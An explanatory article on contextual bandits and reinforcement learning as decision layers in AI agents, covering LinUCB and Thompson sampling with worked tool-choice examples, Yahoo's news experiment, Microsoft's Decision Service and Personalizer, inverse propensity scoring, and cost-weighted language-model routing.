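# Contextual bandits and reinforcement learning as decision layers in deployed AI agents

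## How a choice under uncertain feedback becomes a bandit or reinforcement learning problem

Contextual bandits and reinforcement learning are two mathematical models of learning by trial and error. In both, a system picks an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its later choices to get higher scores. Web companies have long used such methods to choose headlines and advertisements. Engineers now build them into AI agents to decide, for example, which language model should answer a request, which tool to call next, or whether to send a notification. The decision layer is the part of a system that makes such choices and can change in response to feedback.

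### One agent and two tools

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. For example, an agent that answers questions for a company's staff might have two tools, a web search and a lookup in the company's own database. Someone asks why a supplier has raised its prices, and the agent runs the web search and gets back three useless pages. Nobody knows whether the database would have done better, because the agent did not call it. The agent could call both tools every time, but each call takes time and money, and calling every tool becomes impractical when there are thirty. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, study an agent that picks from a list of tools and receives feedback only for the tool it picked.

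The context, usually written as a list of numbers x, is what the system knows when it chooses. Here it might record how much of the question concerns company records and how much concerns recent news. Each tool is an action, called an arm in bandit papers. The reward is a number that scores the chosen action, such as 1 if the tool returned something usable and 0 if not. A policy is a rule that maps each context to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

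Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, describe a procedure that repeats in rounds. In each round, the algorithm observes the context, chooses an action based on earlier rounds, receives the reward for that action, and updates its rule using the context, action and reward. It never observes rewards for the actions it did not choose. This problem is called a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several levers with unknown payouts and can learn about a lever only by pulling it. "Contextual" means the gambler gets some information before each pull. The model also treats the rounds as separate, so pulling a lever does not change the machines or what the gambler will see next.

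Supervised learning, the method behind most spam filters and image classifiers, gets richer feedback than a bandit algorithm. Every training example comes with the right answer, so a photograph labeled "cat" can correct an image classifier whatever it guessed. If the agent's log were a table with one row per question and one column per tool, a supervised learner would get the whole table, while a bandit algorithm gets only the cell in each row for the tool it chose. Researchers can fill in the missing cells in a laboratory by running every option on every question, but a deployed system can seldom afford to. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026), which studies the choice among language models, includes for comparison an "oracle" algorithm that receives the rewards of all the options in every round.

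Regret is the price of not knowing. Over T rounds it is the expected reward of the best choices minus the expected reward of the choices the algorithm made:

Regret(T) = E[total reward of the best choices] − E[total reward of the algorithm's choices]

If the best policy would get a usable result on 80% of questions and the algorithm gets one on 60%, the regret after 1,000 questions is 200 usable results. The regret depends on how "best" is defined. Li and colleagues compare the algorithm against the best action in every round. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey, compares it against the best policy in a given set, which is a more common standard for contextual bandits and a less demanding one. If every policy in the set ignores the one feature of the questions that matters, an algorithm can match the best of them and still choose badly.

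Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that this is possible because errors in predicting rewards limit how large regret can be. If every prediction is within 0.05 of the truth, the action with the highest prediction is at most 0.1 worse than the best one. Accurate predictions are therefore enough to keep regret low, but a system improves its predictions only for the actions it tries.

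### Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling

A greedy algorithm, which always takes the action with the highest estimated average reward, can get stuck on an inferior action. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions that succeed with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. Suppose it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice. The estimate for that action rises while the other two stay at 0.5, so the algorithm keeps choosing it. This can continue indefinitely, because more data bring the estimate closer to 0.7, which is still above 0.5.

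Exploration means choosing an action that does not look best in order to learn about it. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. It takes a few lines of code and keeps trying every action.

Epsilon-greedy, however, ignores what it has learned about each action when it picks its random trials. Russo and colleagues imagine one action with 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, another with 400 in 1,000, and a third with two in five. Trying the second action again would be a waste, since it is almost certainly worse than the first. The third might be better than the first, but it has had too few attempts to tell. Epsilon-greedy gives the second and third actions the same share of random trials. A constant ε also makes regret grow in proportion to the number of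 rounds, because the random trials never stop. At ε = 0.1, one question in ten still goes to a random tool after a million rounds. Li and colleagues note that the loss per round falls to zero if ε shrinks at a suitable rate.

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. For rewards of 0 and 1, the algorithm counts the successes S and failures F of each action. In every round, it draws a random success rate for each action from that action's Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 that peaks near the observed rate and narrows as the counts grow. It takes the action with the highest draw, observes the reward, and adds one to that action's S if the reward is 1 or to its F if the reward is 0.

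In the example of the three actions, this procedure picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities, given the data so far, that each action is the best. It almost never picks the clearly inferior action, but it picks the little-known one in nearly a fifth of the rounds until there is enough data to tell which action is best. Russo and colleagues list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that had used the method by 2017.

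Real rewards are often fractions, such as a quality rating of 0.7. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) handles such a rating by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and counting heads as a success and tails as a failure. It also gives a bound on expected regret for K actions over T rounds, of order √(KT ln T). With a hundred times as many rounds, this bound grows somewhat more than tenfold, so the bound on regret per round falls to a little over a tenth of its previous value. The bound applies to the version without contexts. With contexts, the algorithm randomly draws the parameters of a reward model instead of separate success rates.

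Both methods choose actions at random, with probabilities that engineers can calculate. If engineers record the probability of each chosen action, called its propensity, they can later reweight the log to estimate how another policy would have performed. This technique is called inverse propensity scoring.

### LinUCB, with one choice worked through

LinUCB does its exploring without randomness. It belongs to the family of upper confidence bound algorithms, which score each action by the highest reward it could plausibly have. Li and colleagues assumed that the expected reward of an action a is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context, x′θₐ, with unknown weights θₐ. For each action the algorithm keeps a square matrix Aₐ, which starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and a list of numbers bₐ, which starts at zero. Its current estimate of the weights is θ̂ₐ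 = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ. This is ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls estimates towards zero while data are few. Each action then gets a score:

score(a) = x′θ̂ₐ + α √(x′Aₐ⁻¹x)

The algorithm takes the action with the highest score, receives the reward r, and updates that action alone:

Aₐ ← Aₐ + xx′  and  bₐ ← bₐ + r x

The square root measures how uncertain the reward estimate is. Each trial makes Aₐ larger in the direction of that trial's context, so the root shrinks for similar contexts and stays large for unfamiliar ones. The constant α sets the weight of this uncertainty. Li and colleagues show that if α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), which is about 2.4 for δ = 0.05, the true expected reward lies within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ. They warn that this formula can be too cautious, and they tuned α on data in their own experiments.

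For the agent with two tools, x holds two numbers, the share of a question that concerns company records and the share that concerns recent news. Every question so far has been purely one or the other. Web search has succeeded on one of three records questions and twelve of fifteen news questions. The database has succeeded on two of three records questions and has never been used on news. The agent now gets the question about the supplier, which is half records and half news, so x = (0.5, 0.5). With α = 1, the calculations are as follows.

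| | Web search | Database lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of A (the other entries are 0) | 4, 16 | 4, 1 |
| b | 1, 12 | 2, 0 |
| Estimated weights | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.50, 0 |
| Estimated reward | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty, √(x′A⁻¹x) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Score | 0.78 | 0.81 |

LinUCB chooses the database, although its estimated reward is half that of the search. The agent has never tried the database on anything related to news, and the bonus for that uncertainty is just large enough to change the choice. Lowering α to 0.5 would reverse it, because the search would then score 0.64 and the database 0.53.

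Suppose the database returns nothing usable, so r = 0. Then b doesn't change, and each of the four entries of A grows by 0.25. For the same question, the estimated reward drops to 0.19 and the uncertainty to 0.49, for a score of 0.68, so the next question of this kind goes to the web search. If the lookup had succeeded, the score would have risen to 0.92 and the next such question would have gone to the database again. Either way, the company got this information by making a call that was probably the worse choice on the evidence at the time.

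### The Yahoo experiment

Li and colleagues designed LinUCB for the Today Module, a panel on Yahoo's front page that highlighted one news article from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. Each article was an action, and a click earned a reward of 1. To build the context, they reduced more than a thousand facts about a reader, such as sex, age band, location and past activity on Yahoo, to six numbers. Five measured how closely the reader resembled each of five typical groups, and the sixth was a constant.

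Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on logged visits rather than live readers. In May 2009 Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to a random slice of its visitors, and the team replayed that log. For each recorded visit, the algorithm selects the article it would have shown. If the visitor saw that article, the evaluator records whether they clicked and passes the result to the algorithm to learn from. Otherwise it discards the visit. Because Yahoo chose the logged articles at random, the remaining visits are a fair sample, and Li and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate is unbiased as long as visits are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. The method needs a lot of data because, with K articles in the pool, it keeps only one visit in K. The team tuned each algorithm on about 4.7 million events from 1 May and tested it on about 36 million from 3 to 9 May. *Unbiased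 Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), a companion paper, covers the evaluation method in the same Yahoo setting.

LinUCB gained 12.5% in clicks over an epsilon-greedy algorithm that used no information about the reader. Epsilon-greedy with the same six-number context as LinUCB gained 10.8%, so most of the improvement came from using context. LinUCB's more sophisticated exploration added less than two percentage points.

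Both percentages describe traffic on which the algorithm only applied what it had learned elsewhere. On traffic where the algorithms were still exploring, LinUCB beat the context-free baseline by 24.2%, while epsilon-greedy with the same context fell 1.2% below it. With a fifth of the training data, however, epsilon-greedy did better on this traffic, gaining 20.1% to LinUCB's 8.7%. LinUCB had a firmer advantage when data were very scarce. With 1% of the data, a version that shares some weights between articles gained 20.1% on the non-exploring traffic, compared with 8.8% for epsilon-greedy with the same sharing. Few AI agents learn from anything close to 36 million events, so the scarce-data result is probably the one that applies to them.

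A replay cannot show whether a week of LinUCB's choices would have changed which readers came back, because the log fixes who arrived and when. More data would not remove this limitation.

### When the choice changes what comes next

The omission may be harmless for a news panel, since the next visitor is usually somebody else. But each choice the office agent makes changes the situation it faces next. After a useless search, it has three irrelevant pages in its working text, less budget left, and a different decision to make.

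A Markov decision process adds this dependence to the model. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines it through a single function, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ with reward r. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, a requirement called the Markov property. For the office agent, the state must therefore include the question, all the results so far, and the current condition of web pages and databases it has not opened. Because an agent cannot see all of this, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, model agents as partially observable processes, in which the agent receives an observation that might not reveal the whole state.

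The quantity to maximise changes too. In place of the next reward, the agent tries to maximise the expected discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. If the agent answers immediately from memory, it is right half the time, so its expected return is 0.5. If it searches, reads the best page and then answers, it is right 90% of the time, but the reward comes two steps later, so its expected return is 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A bandit that scored every step by its immediate reward would never search, because searching earns nothing by itself. The textbook chapter gives a similar example of a robot that collects empty cans. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot loses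 three cans' worth of reward and has to wait for rescue.

A reinforcement learning problem with only one step is the same as a bandit problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the older way of training chatbots on human preferences as this degenerate case, in which the episode ends after one prompt, one response and one score.

Longer episodes bring a problem that bandits do not have. When a run of many steps fails, the learner has to work out which step caused the failure, a task called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, reports that agent runs commonly last from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word-pieces that language models read and write. When the whole run gets one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens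 of sound actions after it.

The survey counts 56 methods for assigning credit, all from January 2024 to July 2026, which suggests the problem is still unsolved. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a typical recent attempt. It combines a score for the whole run with a score from comparing individual steps, and weights the two at each step according to how improbable the model's response was. In two simulated environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (online shopping), it had the highest average success rate of the methods compared, though the tests used small models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

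Sometimes no amount of logged data is enough to determine which choice is better. Chenchen Zhang proves this with a small construction, which can be restated as a choice between two tools. A hidden fact, true of half the tasks, determines which tool the agent picks, and every logged run succeeds. In one possible world, tool A would have worked on every task, while tool B works only on the tasks where the agent used it. In another, the reverse is true. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no calculation from the logs can determine which tool is better. To find out, someone has to restore the situation as it was before the choice and run the other tool. Picking tools at random from the start would also have distinguished the two worlds, which is one more reason for a system to explore.

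### Three places for the decision layer

The decision layer can sit above the language model, as a router that picks one of several models for each request. *OrcaRouter* (2026) encodes the request as a context vector and combines response quality, cost and any operational penalties into a single reward. Its policy starts from a complete table of feedback on every candidate model. In use, it either stays frozen or keeps learning from feedback on the models it picks. The bandit model fits well here because each request calls for one choice and is often unrelated to the next request.

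A bandit can also make a choice at each step of the agent's work. Yu and colleagues leave the language model frozen and use a LinUCB layer to pick the next tool, with the model's internal vector at that moment as the context. They treat every step as a bandit round, though they acknowledge that the problem is sequential because each action changes the history on which later steps depend. This shortcut is reasonable if a tool that helps now generally helps the whole task, but it is a poor choice for tasks such as a search that earns no reward until the final answer.

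Alternatively, an agent may have no separate decision layer because the decision rule lies in the model's weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model itself as the policy, which takes a prompt and outputs an action. Training adjusts the weights, usually by policy gradient, to make actions from high-reward runs more likely. The action can be any text the model can write, including a tool call, so the model isn't limited to a fixed list of options. Mistakes in the reward also have wider effects. An operator can reset a badly trained router without changing the models behind it, but training the model's weights on a faulty reward may cause errors on tasks that weren't part of the training.

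### What the framing assumes

The theory of bandits makes promises only under certain conditions, and a deployed agent can break any of them. Five matter most in practice.

- The system has a known list of actions. *OrcaRouter* keeps its pool of models fixed within an interval and changes it only between intervals. LinUCB tolerates more turnover, since it can start a new article from the identity matrix and zero, but it still needs to know which articles are on offer.
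- The reward arrives promptly and measures what the designers want. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns about a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces: it might find a way to capture them even at the cost of the game.
- Exploration is affordable. A dull headline costs a reader a moment. A pointless tool call costs more, and when the action is medical advice a random choice may be out of the question.
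- Conditions are stable, or the context accounts for the ways in which they are not. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) places contextual bandits midway between fixed rewards and rewards that an adversary sets: the rewards may shift, but observable contexts must explain the shift completely. If a supplier quietly updates one of the models behind a router and nothing in x records it, the old data mislead.
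- One choice has no lasting effect on the next. Someone who gets three pointless notifications in a morning may switch them off, and after that no policy, however good, can earn anything from that person.

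## Microsoft's Decision Service and the logging of random choices

The Yahoo team could test LinUCB on old logs because Yahoo had shown some of its visitors articles picked purely at random. Few companies want to do that for long, since random headlines get fewer clicks. The Decision Service, which Microsoft Research announced in July 2016, needs less randomness. It usually takes the action that looks best, mixes in some random choices, and logs the probability, or propensity, of every choice.

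*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) presents the service as the first general-purpose system for contextual bandits. Web companies had used bandits before, but each had built its own version, and the details were subtle enough that most developers got them wrong. In software, "technical debt" means the extra work that shortcuts create later. Much of the debt in a bandit system comes from errors in the data, because a team can log the wrong thing for months before anyone notices that the policy learned from it is bad.

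### Explore, log, learn, deploy

The service runs a loop of four steps: explore, log, learn and deploy. When a reader opens MSN, Microsoft's news site, a program on the web server takes the context x, draws an article a at random from the probabilities that the current policy assigns, and returns it. At the same time, the program sends x, a and the propensity p to the log under a key that identifies the decision. If the reader clicks, the browser reports the reward r under the same key, and the log joins both entries into a single record (x, a, r, p). The learner updates the policy from these records, and the deploy step stores the new version where the web servers can fetch it. On MSN, the servers get a new policy every five minutes.

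A learner needs the propensity, p, as well as the context, the action and the reward, because the old policy decided which articles to show and how often. If that policy picked an article 1% of the time, the log has few records of it, and without p an engineer can't tell how many more there would be under a policy that favoured it.

A system that never explores has a worse problem. If it has come to believe that older readers dislike sport, it shows them none, so no click ever contradicts the belief, and it then retrains on data in which older readers only read politics. This is a feedback loop: the system sees results only for what it chose, and those results shape what it chooses next. A bigger log does not help, because the same belief shaped every record in it. (Some feedback loops also change the people involved; this one only distorts the data.)

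Agarwal and colleagues had an unusually clear example in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. When a customer's virtual machine stopped responding, Azure always waited ten minutes before moving it elsewhere. The records therefore showed whether and when each machine recovered within that time, and the team could work out how much time any shorter wait would have wasted. They estimated that a learned policy would reduce wasted time by 19%. But once such a policy is in use, the records are no longer complete, because if it moves a machine after two minutes, nobody finds out whether the machine would have recovered in the third.

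### Evaluating a policy that nobody has run

Inverse propensity scoring estimates the average reward of a new policy π from N logged records:

estimate(π) = (1/N) Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} · rₜ / pₜ

The term 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} equals 1 if the new policy would have taken the logged action and 0 if not. So the method keeps only the rewards from records where the new policy matches the logged action, divides each by the action's propensity, and averages over the whole log.

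Suppose the office agent runs epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.5 and currently prefers the web search, so it calls the search with probability 0.75 and the database with probability 0.25. An engineer wants to know how well the agent would do under a different policy that sends questions about company records to the database and questions about news to the search. The log has six events.

| Event | Question | Tool called | Reward | Propensity | New policy's tool | Contribution |
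|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records | Search | 0 | 0.75 | Database | 0 |
| 2 | News | Search | 1 | 0.75 | Search | 1.33 |
| 3 | Records | Database | 1 | 0.25 | Database | 4 |
| 4 | News | Search | 0 | 0.75 | Search | 0 |
| 5 | Records | Search | 0 | 0.75 | Database | 0 |
| 6 | News | Database | 0 | 0.25 | Search | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.33, and dividing by six gives 0.89. The agent itself got a usable result on two of the six questions, or 0.33, so the new policy looks much better. Event 3 counts for four because the agent calls the database on only one question in four, so each success there also represents three others that the agent did not observe. The same six rows also give estimates for a policy that always searches (0.22) and one that always uses the database (0.67).

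The estimate is unbiased, and the proof is short. For a given question, let a* be the tool that the new policy would call, and p the probability that the logging system calls it. With probability p the event contributes r/p, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore

p × (expected reward of a*) / p + (1 − p) × 0 = expected reward of a*

The propensity cancels, and averaging what remains over all the questions that might arrive gives exactly the expected reward of the new policy, whatever policy collected the data. The Yahoo replay works for much the same reason, in the special case where every article has the same propensity.

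An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. If the lookup in event 3 had failed, the estimate for the new policy would have been 0.22 instead of 0.89, so six events are too few for choosing a policy. Doubly robust estimation, a variant that also uses a model of the reward, can make the estimate less noisy.

The proof also fails if p is zero, because p can no longer be cancelled. If the agent had never called the database, no record would match a policy that always calls it, and the estimate for that policy would be 0 however good the database was and however many such records were logged. LinUCB has this problem because it never randomises, so in any round the action it takes has a propensity of 1 and the others have 0. A company that wants to evaluate other policies later has a reason to prefer a method that randomises, even if LinUCB would earn slightly more reward in the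 meantime.

### Testing many policies on one log

Engineers rarely have just one alternative in mind, and with enough candidates one will look good by luck. The logarithm in the error bound comes from guarding against this. For a single policy, the chance that the estimate misses the truth by more than a margin m falls exponentially with the number of events, roughly as e^(−cεNm²). Here ε is the lowest probability that the system ever gives to an action, and c is a constant. With K policies, the chance that at least one estimate misses is at most K times as large. To keep it below δ, the engineers need about

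N = ln(K/δ) / (cεm²)

events. Because K appears only inside the logarithm, it hardly matters. At δ = 0.05, going from a thousand policies to a billion multiplies the data needed by about 2.4.

In an A/B test, the usual way for web companies to compare two versions of a page, each policy needs its own group of visitors, so the number of visitors needed grows at least in proportion to the number of policies. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that evaluating a billion policies from logged random choices takes as much data as 21 A/B tests (the natural logarithm of a billion is about 21). The policies do not have to exist when the system collects the data. Complex, a media site that used the service, began with plain epsilon-greedy. The team found from its log, without another live experiment, that a different exploration method, learning rate and set of context features would get more clicks.

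The amount of data needed depends heavily on ε in the formula. MSN explored on 33% of requests and typically had tens of articles to choose from. With 30 articles, each has a probability of at least 0.33/30 = 0.011, so a click on an article that the policy would not otherwise have picked counts as about 91 clicks. A few such clicks can change an estimate substantially. Halving the exploration or doubling the number of articles doubles the data needed for the same accuracy.

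### Four ways the data go wrong

All of this assumes that the records are correct. Agarwal and colleagues name four sources of failure that they or others had encountered in practice: partial feedback and the bias it causes, incorrect data collection, changes in the environment, and weak monitoring and debugging. To measure the effects of some of these, they trained a policy on 80% of a day of MSN data and tested it on the rest. With correct data, the performance estimated in training was within 5% of that on the test data. They then corrupted the training data in ways they had seen in practice.

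The systems that the Decision Service replaced at its content sites did not explore, so they could not evaluate the articles they did not choose. Delayed feedback adds another bias. Readers click on some headlines within seconds and on others only after a while. If the learner is updated as each click arrives, a clickbait article accumulates successes before the clicks on slower articles come in, and the policy temporarily shifts towards clickbait. The service prevents this by holding every record for the same fixed period, ten minutes on MSN, before passing it to the learner. If no click has come by then, the reward is 0. On MSN, the learner is therefore always at least ten minutes behind, and later clicks are not counted. When the team simulated the bias by moving the clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the others, the policy's estimated performance in training was 1.3 times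 its performance in the test. With a constant learning rate, which gives recent data more influence, the factor was 1.7.

**Incorrect data collection.** MSN's editors sometimes lock an article in place, for example when news breaks, which can override the algorithm's choice. A typical system then logs the article the reader saw with the propensity of the article the algorithm picked. If the algorithm picked an obscure article with probability 0.01 and the editors replaced it with a major story, a click on that story would count as a hundred clicks. When the team overrode 10% of the actions in the training data, the estimate was off by a factor of three.

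Other mistakes are harder to spot, such as storing the algorithm's choice among the context features. One feature is then 1 for the chosen article and 0 for the rest, and the learner comes to rely on it, although it does not exist yet when the next decision has to be made. This mistake produced the largest discrepancy, a factor of 8.7. Features that were present in training but missing in use gave a factor of 2.4. To simulate another program updating the browsing history, the team replaced it with default values in a fifth of the records, which gave a factor of 1.2.

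The remedy is to log the context x, the action a and its probability p at the moment of the decision, storing the values themselves rather than a reference to a database entry that may change. The logged probability then remains correct when an editor intervenes. Logging alone does not determine what reward to assign to an article that no reader saw. On MSN, the service optimises the top position only when the editors have not locked it.

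The environment can change after a policy is trained. A big news story can suddenly shift the interests of MSN's readers, and the business rules that process the algorithm's output also change over time. Inverse propensity scoring does not correct for these changes, because it estimates how a policy would have done on the days in the log. The team trained a policy on one day of MSN data and tested it on the next two days without updating it. On the second day it got 73% as many clicks as a policy trained on that day's data, and on the third day it got 46%.

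The service therefore keeps learning. Most learning algorithms make smaller adjustments as data accumulate, which works when conditions are stable. Conditions at MSN change, so the team resets the size of the adjustments every day. In a replay of one day's data, a policy starting afresh overtook the editors' ordering after 65,000 interactions, about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, and finished the day 42% ahead. A site with 35,000 events a day, such as Complex, would need almost two days to collect 65,000.

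**Weak monitoring and debugging.** A bandit system is hard to debug because it chooses at random and changes constantly, so a fault may never recur. The Decision Service seeds its random number generator with each event's key, and it records which version of the policy made each decision and the order in which the learner processed events. Engineers can then rerun everything offline and get the same choices. Such a replay helped them explain a poor model on MSN. They had started it from an earlier model whose training data covered too narrow a range, and a bug in the learning software then confined its predictions to values that did not fit the actual rewards. Continuously scoring alternative policies could also warn a team when the live policy performs worse than a simple fallback, although no customer had yet used such alarms.

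### What the deployments gained

| Deployment | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MSN, "Slate" section of the homepage | Editors' ordering | More than 25% in click-through rate |
| MSN, "Panel" section of the homepage | Editors' ordering | 5.3% in click-through rate |
| Complex, articles and videos | Editors' choices | More than 30% |
| TrackRevenue, landing pages for advertisements | Epsilon-greedy bandit without context | 18% in revenue |

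MSN ran its comparisons as A/B tests on live readers, which are stronger evidence than a replay. The editors' ordering was also a strong baseline, since it had beaten MSN's earlier attempts at machine learning. The Panel's 5.3% gain may matter more than the Slate's larger one because the Panel gets ten times the traffic. If readers click at similar rates in both, the Panel's gain means about twice as many extra clicks. In early 2016 MSN made the service the default for all logged-in users.

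The comparisons with editors combine several advantages, since the service tailors its choices to each reader and updates every few minutes, and an editor's list does neither. TrackRevenue's 18% gain is easier to interpret because its old system was already a bandit that explored in a similar way. Most of that gain should therefore come from using context, as most of the gain did at Yahoo.

Daily gains ranged from 18% to 55% on MSN in a test in December 2015 and from 7% to 112% on Complex in March 2016. Complex has far less traffic, so more of its variation is probably noise.

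MSN could explore on a third of its requests because editors had already selected every article in the pool, so even a random choice was a story they thought worth publishing. An agent that picks at random among thirty tools may pick one that is unsuitable for the request.

The live tests also give some evidence on whether a policy trained on clicks drives readers away, which the Yahoo replay could not show. On MSN, the number of sessions per user and the average session length held steady or improved. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that clicks were aligned with the site's longer-term goals in this case. However, the Slate experiment lasted two weeks, and readers may take longer to tire of a site.

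### Azure Personalizer

Microsoft released a public preview of a product based on the research, the "Custom Decision Service", in May 2017. That pilot became Azure Personalizer, a cloud service that any company could rent, according to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Lance Olson, a director at Azure, told VentureBeat that Microsoft had also tested it on the Xbox, where it decided what players saw when they turned on their consoles.

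Personalizer reduced the loop to two requests. Microsoft's *How Personalizer works* explains that a customer's program sends the context and the possible actions in a "Rank" call, and the service either returns the action its model prefers or explores, at a rate the customer sets. The program later sends a score in a "Reward" call. Personalizer kept the fixed delay as a setting, and if no reward arrives within that time, Microsoft logs a default value. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions*, the service needs a few thousand rewards before its rankings become useful.

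A business may not want its users to see a few thousand poor choices, so Microsoft added apprentice mode. In this mode, the business's existing rules keep making every decision while Personalizer learns to imitate them. Once Personalizer matches the rules 60–80% of the time, the business can switch it to online mode, and only then does it start to explore. The business can also train it on old records, and Microsoft estimates that it needs about 50,000 of them to reach this level of match.

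In Apprentice mode, Personalizer can never outperform the rules it copies. Inverse propensity scoring gives one explanation. Existing rules that never choose at random have a propensity of 1 for their own choice and 0 for everything else. Personalizer therefore receives the same reward as the rules when its choice matches theirs and nothing when it differs, so its total can at best equal theirs, even if every different choice would have been an improvement. Apprentice mode can show that the data arrive intact and that the context features carry some information, but it cannot show whether Personalizer will earn more reward than the rules. Microsoft warns against using it for that purpose in the Personalizer documentation.

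Microsoft also warns in the documentation that apprentice mode may work poorly on sites where editors choose the content, because they may choose it for reasons unrelated to the features the service receives. MSN, the research project's most prominent success, was such a site. For these cases Microsoft suggests going online for a while, or running an A/B test, and comparing the results. Both mean exploring on real customers, which apprentice mode was meant to delay.

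Microsoft stopped accepting new Personalizer set-ups on 20 September 2023 and planned to retire the service on 1 October 2026. The notice in Microsoft's *Archieven met updates* (2023), the Dutch edition of its list of Azure changes, gives no reason, and MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services* reported that the company had offered none. Two anomaly-detection services had the same retirement date, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the bandit approach worked for customers. Microsoft advised Personalizer customers to move to learning-loop, an open-source project that they would have to run themselves.

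## Choosing which language model answers a request

A company that passes its users' requests to language models can explore with little risk, much as MSN could with its vetted articles, because most of the models it can rent will give a passable answer to most requests. Their prices, however, differ widely. In the logs used in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the largest model cost about 65 times as much per query as the smallest.

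A router picks one model for each request before any model starts writing. The bandit framework suits this choice well because the list of actions is short and one request seldom affects the next. Within seconds, the company knows exactly what the chosen model cost and how long it took. The quality of the answer is harder to determine because often nobody has graded it.

### One request and three weights on cost

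*OrcaRouter*, by Zhenghua Bao and colleagues at the company Continuum AI, combines these quantities in one formula:

reward = w_q × quality − w_c × cost − w_d × delay − penalty

Quality runs from 0 to 1. Cost and delay are fractions of a maximum the operator sets, and anything above the maximum counts as 1. By default, the weights are 1 for quality, 0.4 for cost and 0.3 for delay. The penalty is 0.5 if the provider refuses the request because it has too much traffic and 0.3 if the answer comes back in the wrong format.

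Suppose an employee asks whether a supplier's contract allows a mid-year price rise. The company can send the question to a small model, a mid-priced model, or a reasoning model, which is slower and more expensive because it works through intermediate steps before it answers. The operator has set the maximum cost at 5 cents and the maximum delay at 60 seconds. With the default weights on quality and delay, the expected rewards are as follows.

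| | Small model | Mid-priced model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Price | 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Delay | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Reward if cost has weight 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | **0.73** |
| Reward if cost has weight 0.4 | 0.58 | **0.68** | 0.58 |
| Reward if cost has weight 2 | **0.55** | 0.52 | −0.22 |

Each of the three models has the highest reward at one of the cost weights, even though the request and the models stay the same. The weight sets how much quality must improve to justify each extra cent. At 0.4, each extra cent lowers the reward by 0.08, so it is worth paying only if it raises quality by at least 0.08. The weight on delay works in the same way. With a cost weight of 0.1, raising the delay weight from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to move the request from the reasoning model to the mid-priced one.

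Few operators know how much money a given gain in quality is worth to them, and some would find it easier to set a limit. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) looks for the lowest cost that still keeps users satisfied with high probability. *ParetoBandit* (2026) instead fixes a long-run budget and adjusts the penalty on cost to stay within it. It also gives older observations less weight, because providers change their prices and sometimes update a model without notice.

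### How OrcaRouter learns

OrcaRouter describes each request with 424 numbers. Forty come from hand-written rules for features such as length, task type, formatting and budget hints. The other 384 come from a small pre-trained language model that gives similar sentences similar lists of numbers. The router then runs LinUCB on all 424 numbers.

Its developers first score every candidate model's answers to the same set of prompts. The weights for model a then follow from a single ridge regression,

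θ̂ₐ = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′rₐ

where X holds the contexts of all the prompts, rₐ holds that model's rewards, and λ controls how strongly the estimates shrink towards zero. Because every model has answered every prompt, the matrix in the brackets is the same for all of them, and so is LinUCB's bonus for uncertainty. At first, therefore, the bonus has no effect on which model wins. It starts to matter only when live requests give some models more data than others.

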